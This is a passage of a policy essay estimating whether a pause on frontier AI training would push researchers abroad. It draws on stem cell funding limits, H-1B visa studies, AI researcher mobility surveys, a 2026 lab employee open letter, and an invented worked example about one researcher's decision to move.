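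Marx and colleagues also describe an engineer in New York whose former employer threatened to sue him for joining a competitor. The competitor offered him a job in its California office instead of its New York one, and he took it. During a domestic pause, a lab could similarly offer Hannah a job in London.

Stem cell scientists faced something closer to a slowdown, because the government restricted support for the research itself. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells to existing cell lines. Scientists could still lawfully study new lines with private or state money, but those who couldn't find any couldn't afford to.

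Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, decided to move to Cambridge before the limits took effect, citing political uncertainty. Aaron Levine of Princeton surveyed American scientists to see whether others might follow, and published the results in *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006). Stem cell scientists in the survey were significantly more likely than other biomedical scientists to have received a job offer in the previous 12 months, according to California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* adds that the difference was especially clear for offers from abroad.

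Getting an offer doesn't mean a scientist moved, though, and a fast-growing field would probably have attracted more offers even without the funding limits. The large migration to Britain that some people had predicted never happened, perhaps partly because scientists had somewhere closer to go. In 2004, California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research. Levine's later paper, *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists*, found that permissive state policies strongly predicted where stem cell scientists wanted to work, at least in the field's early years.

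A voluntary pause by a few labs would leave researchers with similarly convenient places to go. A federal ban on frontier training would not, because no state could exempt its own labs. Since California stayed open to stem cell researchers, their case can't show how many American scientists would have emigrated if it had closed too. That case also involved a loss of funding, which a rich employer can replace, whereas a criminal ban would stop even a well-funded lab.

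### Companies that move the job

An employer that can't use someone in the United States may recruit abroad without waiting for anyone to resign. In fiscal year 2004, the annual cap on new H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers, fell from 195,000 to 65,000. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Glennon (2020) used visa records and data on American multinationals to study how firms responded.

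Firms that relied heavily on skilled foreign workers increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27 per cent more than other firms, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). For each visa rejection, multinationals hired 0.4 people abroad on average, and the most globalised firms hired 0.9.

In the invented example, closing US startups affects 300 people, and under the formula only 34 of them, about one in nine, move to foreign offices. Glennon's ratios suggest that this may be too low for labs that already operate in several countries. But she counted jobs, and the person a company hired in Toronto may not have been the one who failed to get an American visa. A lab could respond to a pause by hiring new people in London while Hannah stayed in San Francisco. That would still move work abroad, but more slowly than transferring people who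 already knew the recipe.

A pause would give companies a stronger motive to move work abroad than the visa cap did. A firm that lost a visa applicant could still do the project in the United States with someone else, while a ban on domestic training would stop the project there. But a frontier lab would need a huge cluster of chips for each new team, and most firms in the visa study didn't.

### Who would consider going far

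For *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues asked AI researchers in autumn 2019 which countries they had more than a 25 per cent chance of moving to within three years. They contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 completed the survey. Of the 209 who lived in the United States, only 37 per cent said no country met that threshold. Many researchers in the United States were therefore open to leaving even when no law was stopping their work.

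Britain, Canada and Switzerland were the most popular destinations after the United States. Among respondents not already living in the country in question, 35 per cent said they might move to Britain, 28 per cent to Canada and 25 per cent to Switzerland. China attracted few respondents overall, but 53 per cent of those with a first degree from China said they might move there.

Levine's *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found a similar division. Permissive policies predicted which countries scientists preferred, but China's appeal to American scientists was largely limited to the Chinese diaspora. In an earlier poll of 2,314 *Nature* readers, which Zwetsloot and colleagues cite, more than 60 per cent expected China to be doing the best work in biology and the physical sciences by 2020, but only 8 per cent said they would move there.

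These results favour the version of the model in which only a minority would consider China, and they help estimate the size of that minority. In the Carnegie Endowment's sample, about 36 per cent of AI researchers working in the United States had taken their first degree in China. If 53 per cent of them would consider going back, and nobody else would, the willing group would be about 190 people in 1,000. With every other exit closed, 77 people would then go to China or the Gulf. That figure would be 66 if the willing group were 100, and 91 under the original formula.

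That estimate could easily be wrong. Only 17 per cent of the people contacted completed the survey, and Chinese labs were much weaker in 2019. People without a Chinese degree might also consider Abu Dhabi, where many people are foreign and many work in English. Seeing a 25 per cent chance of moving is also different from planning to move, and only a tenth of the researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed had joined Chinese institutions.

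Ninety-one per cent of respondents said that professional opportunities would affect a decision to move, 79 per cent said the same of lifestyle and culture, 66 per cent of the political climate and 60 per cent of personal relationships. A slowdown would make Beijing more attractive professionally, because frontier work would still be available there. But it would not remove other reasons to stay away, such as a spouse's job in California or a dislike of China's political system. The minority willing to move there would probably grow after the nearer exits closed, but it would be unlikely to include most researchers.

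### Whether researchers want to go on

Some researchers would stay because they agree with the slowdown. In July 2026, employees of leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing the development of AI that automates AI research. A copy of the signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 entries on the day of publication, some of them anonymous, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counted 1,224 the next day.

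The letter's signers asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown, so their signatures don't show how many of them would accept one now. Signing also carried little professional risk. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios.

The signers were a small part of the workforce, at an estimated 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to figures quoted by thezvi that use staff numbers from LinkedIn. But many employees who didn't sign may not have seen the letter, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did several people who work on pretraining at OpenAI. Recruiters and sales staff also signed, but their departure would matter much less.

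The comments on the list show that support often depends on who else slows down. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics there, supported having the tools but said the United States should avoid slowing down while its competitors continued. The Decoder concluded from such comments that signing did not mean agreement.

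A person who shares Moore's view could accept a restriction that included China but object to a pause by a few American labs. Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* quotes Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee, on why people keep building a technology they think could cause human extinction. He cites commercial incentives and the belief that they are racing against less responsible developers. A researcher with that belief has a reason to leave a paused lab for an American rival, but much less reason to join one of the foreign labs they worry about. If every major developer stopped, the race would no longer be a reason to continue, but commercial incentives might still be.

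The employees who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill made a stronger commitment, because it would stop work at their own companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that the most likely result of the present course was human catastrophe. Both would probably accept a statutory pause.

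Some people have already given up frontier work without a law forcing them to, which is better evidence than signatures. Jonathan Richard Schwarz left Google DeepMind after seven years and rejected offers from other AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, resigned from Anthropic in September.

If the most worried people resign before a slowdown begins, those still at the labs will on average be keener to continue their work. A poll of all lab employees could then overstate how many of them would be content to stay if an exit closed.

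### Short and long slowdowns

Even a researcher who badly wants to continue has little reason to move if the slowdown will end before the new job starts. Suppose Hannah estimates how many months of frontier work would make up for the losses from moving, including lost shares and disruption to her family. Moving is worthwhile if the slowdown will last longer than the wait for the new job plus those months. The table uses invented values for her.

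| Exit | Wait for the job | Cost of moving | Worth taking if the slowdown lasts more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| US startup | 1 month | 3 months | 4 months |
| Lab in Paris | 4 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Lab in Abu Dhabi | 6 months | 30 months | 36 months |

If Hannah expects a pause to last six weeks, she stays even though every exit is open. If she expects it to last a year, she joins a startup, or stays if the law has closed that exit. She would go to Paris only if she expected the pause to last more than 16 months, and to Abu Dhabi only if Paris was closed too and she expected it to last more than three years. A short restriction can therefore close nearby exits without diverting many researchers, but more would go abroad if they expected it to last.

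Hannah may not know how long the pause will last, since one like that in the Sanders and Casar bill has no set end date. Suppose US startups are closed and she thinks the pause is equally likely to last three months or three years.

If she leaves for Paris at once, there is a 50% chance that the pause will end before her new job begins and she will gain nothing. Otherwise she gains 32 months of frontier work. Her average gain is 16 months, but moving sets her back the equivalent of 12, which leaves four. If she waits three months, she will learn whether the pause is going to continue. If it is, moving then gives her 29 months of frontier work, or 17 after the same deduction. She has only a 50% chance of needing to move, so waiting gains her 8.5 months on average, more than twice as much as leaving at once.

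An uncertain pause could cause few departures at first and many later. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short to test this. Some researchers might still leave early, because only a few foreign labs can do frontier work and the best jobs might go to the first applicants. They might also hurry if they expected Congress to extend the ban to Americans abroad.

Late departures would probably do less to help foreign labs catch up, because Hannah's recipe would be out of date. By then she might also have settled into another field. But a long slowdown would give foreign employers time to build data centres and make better offers, so more researchers might have somewhere to go just as they lost patience.

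A paused lab could persuade more researchers to wait by announcing a credible end date. That is easy when the lab needs two weeks to repair its security, but much harder when the slowdown depends on solving a safety problem, because nobody can promise when that will happen.
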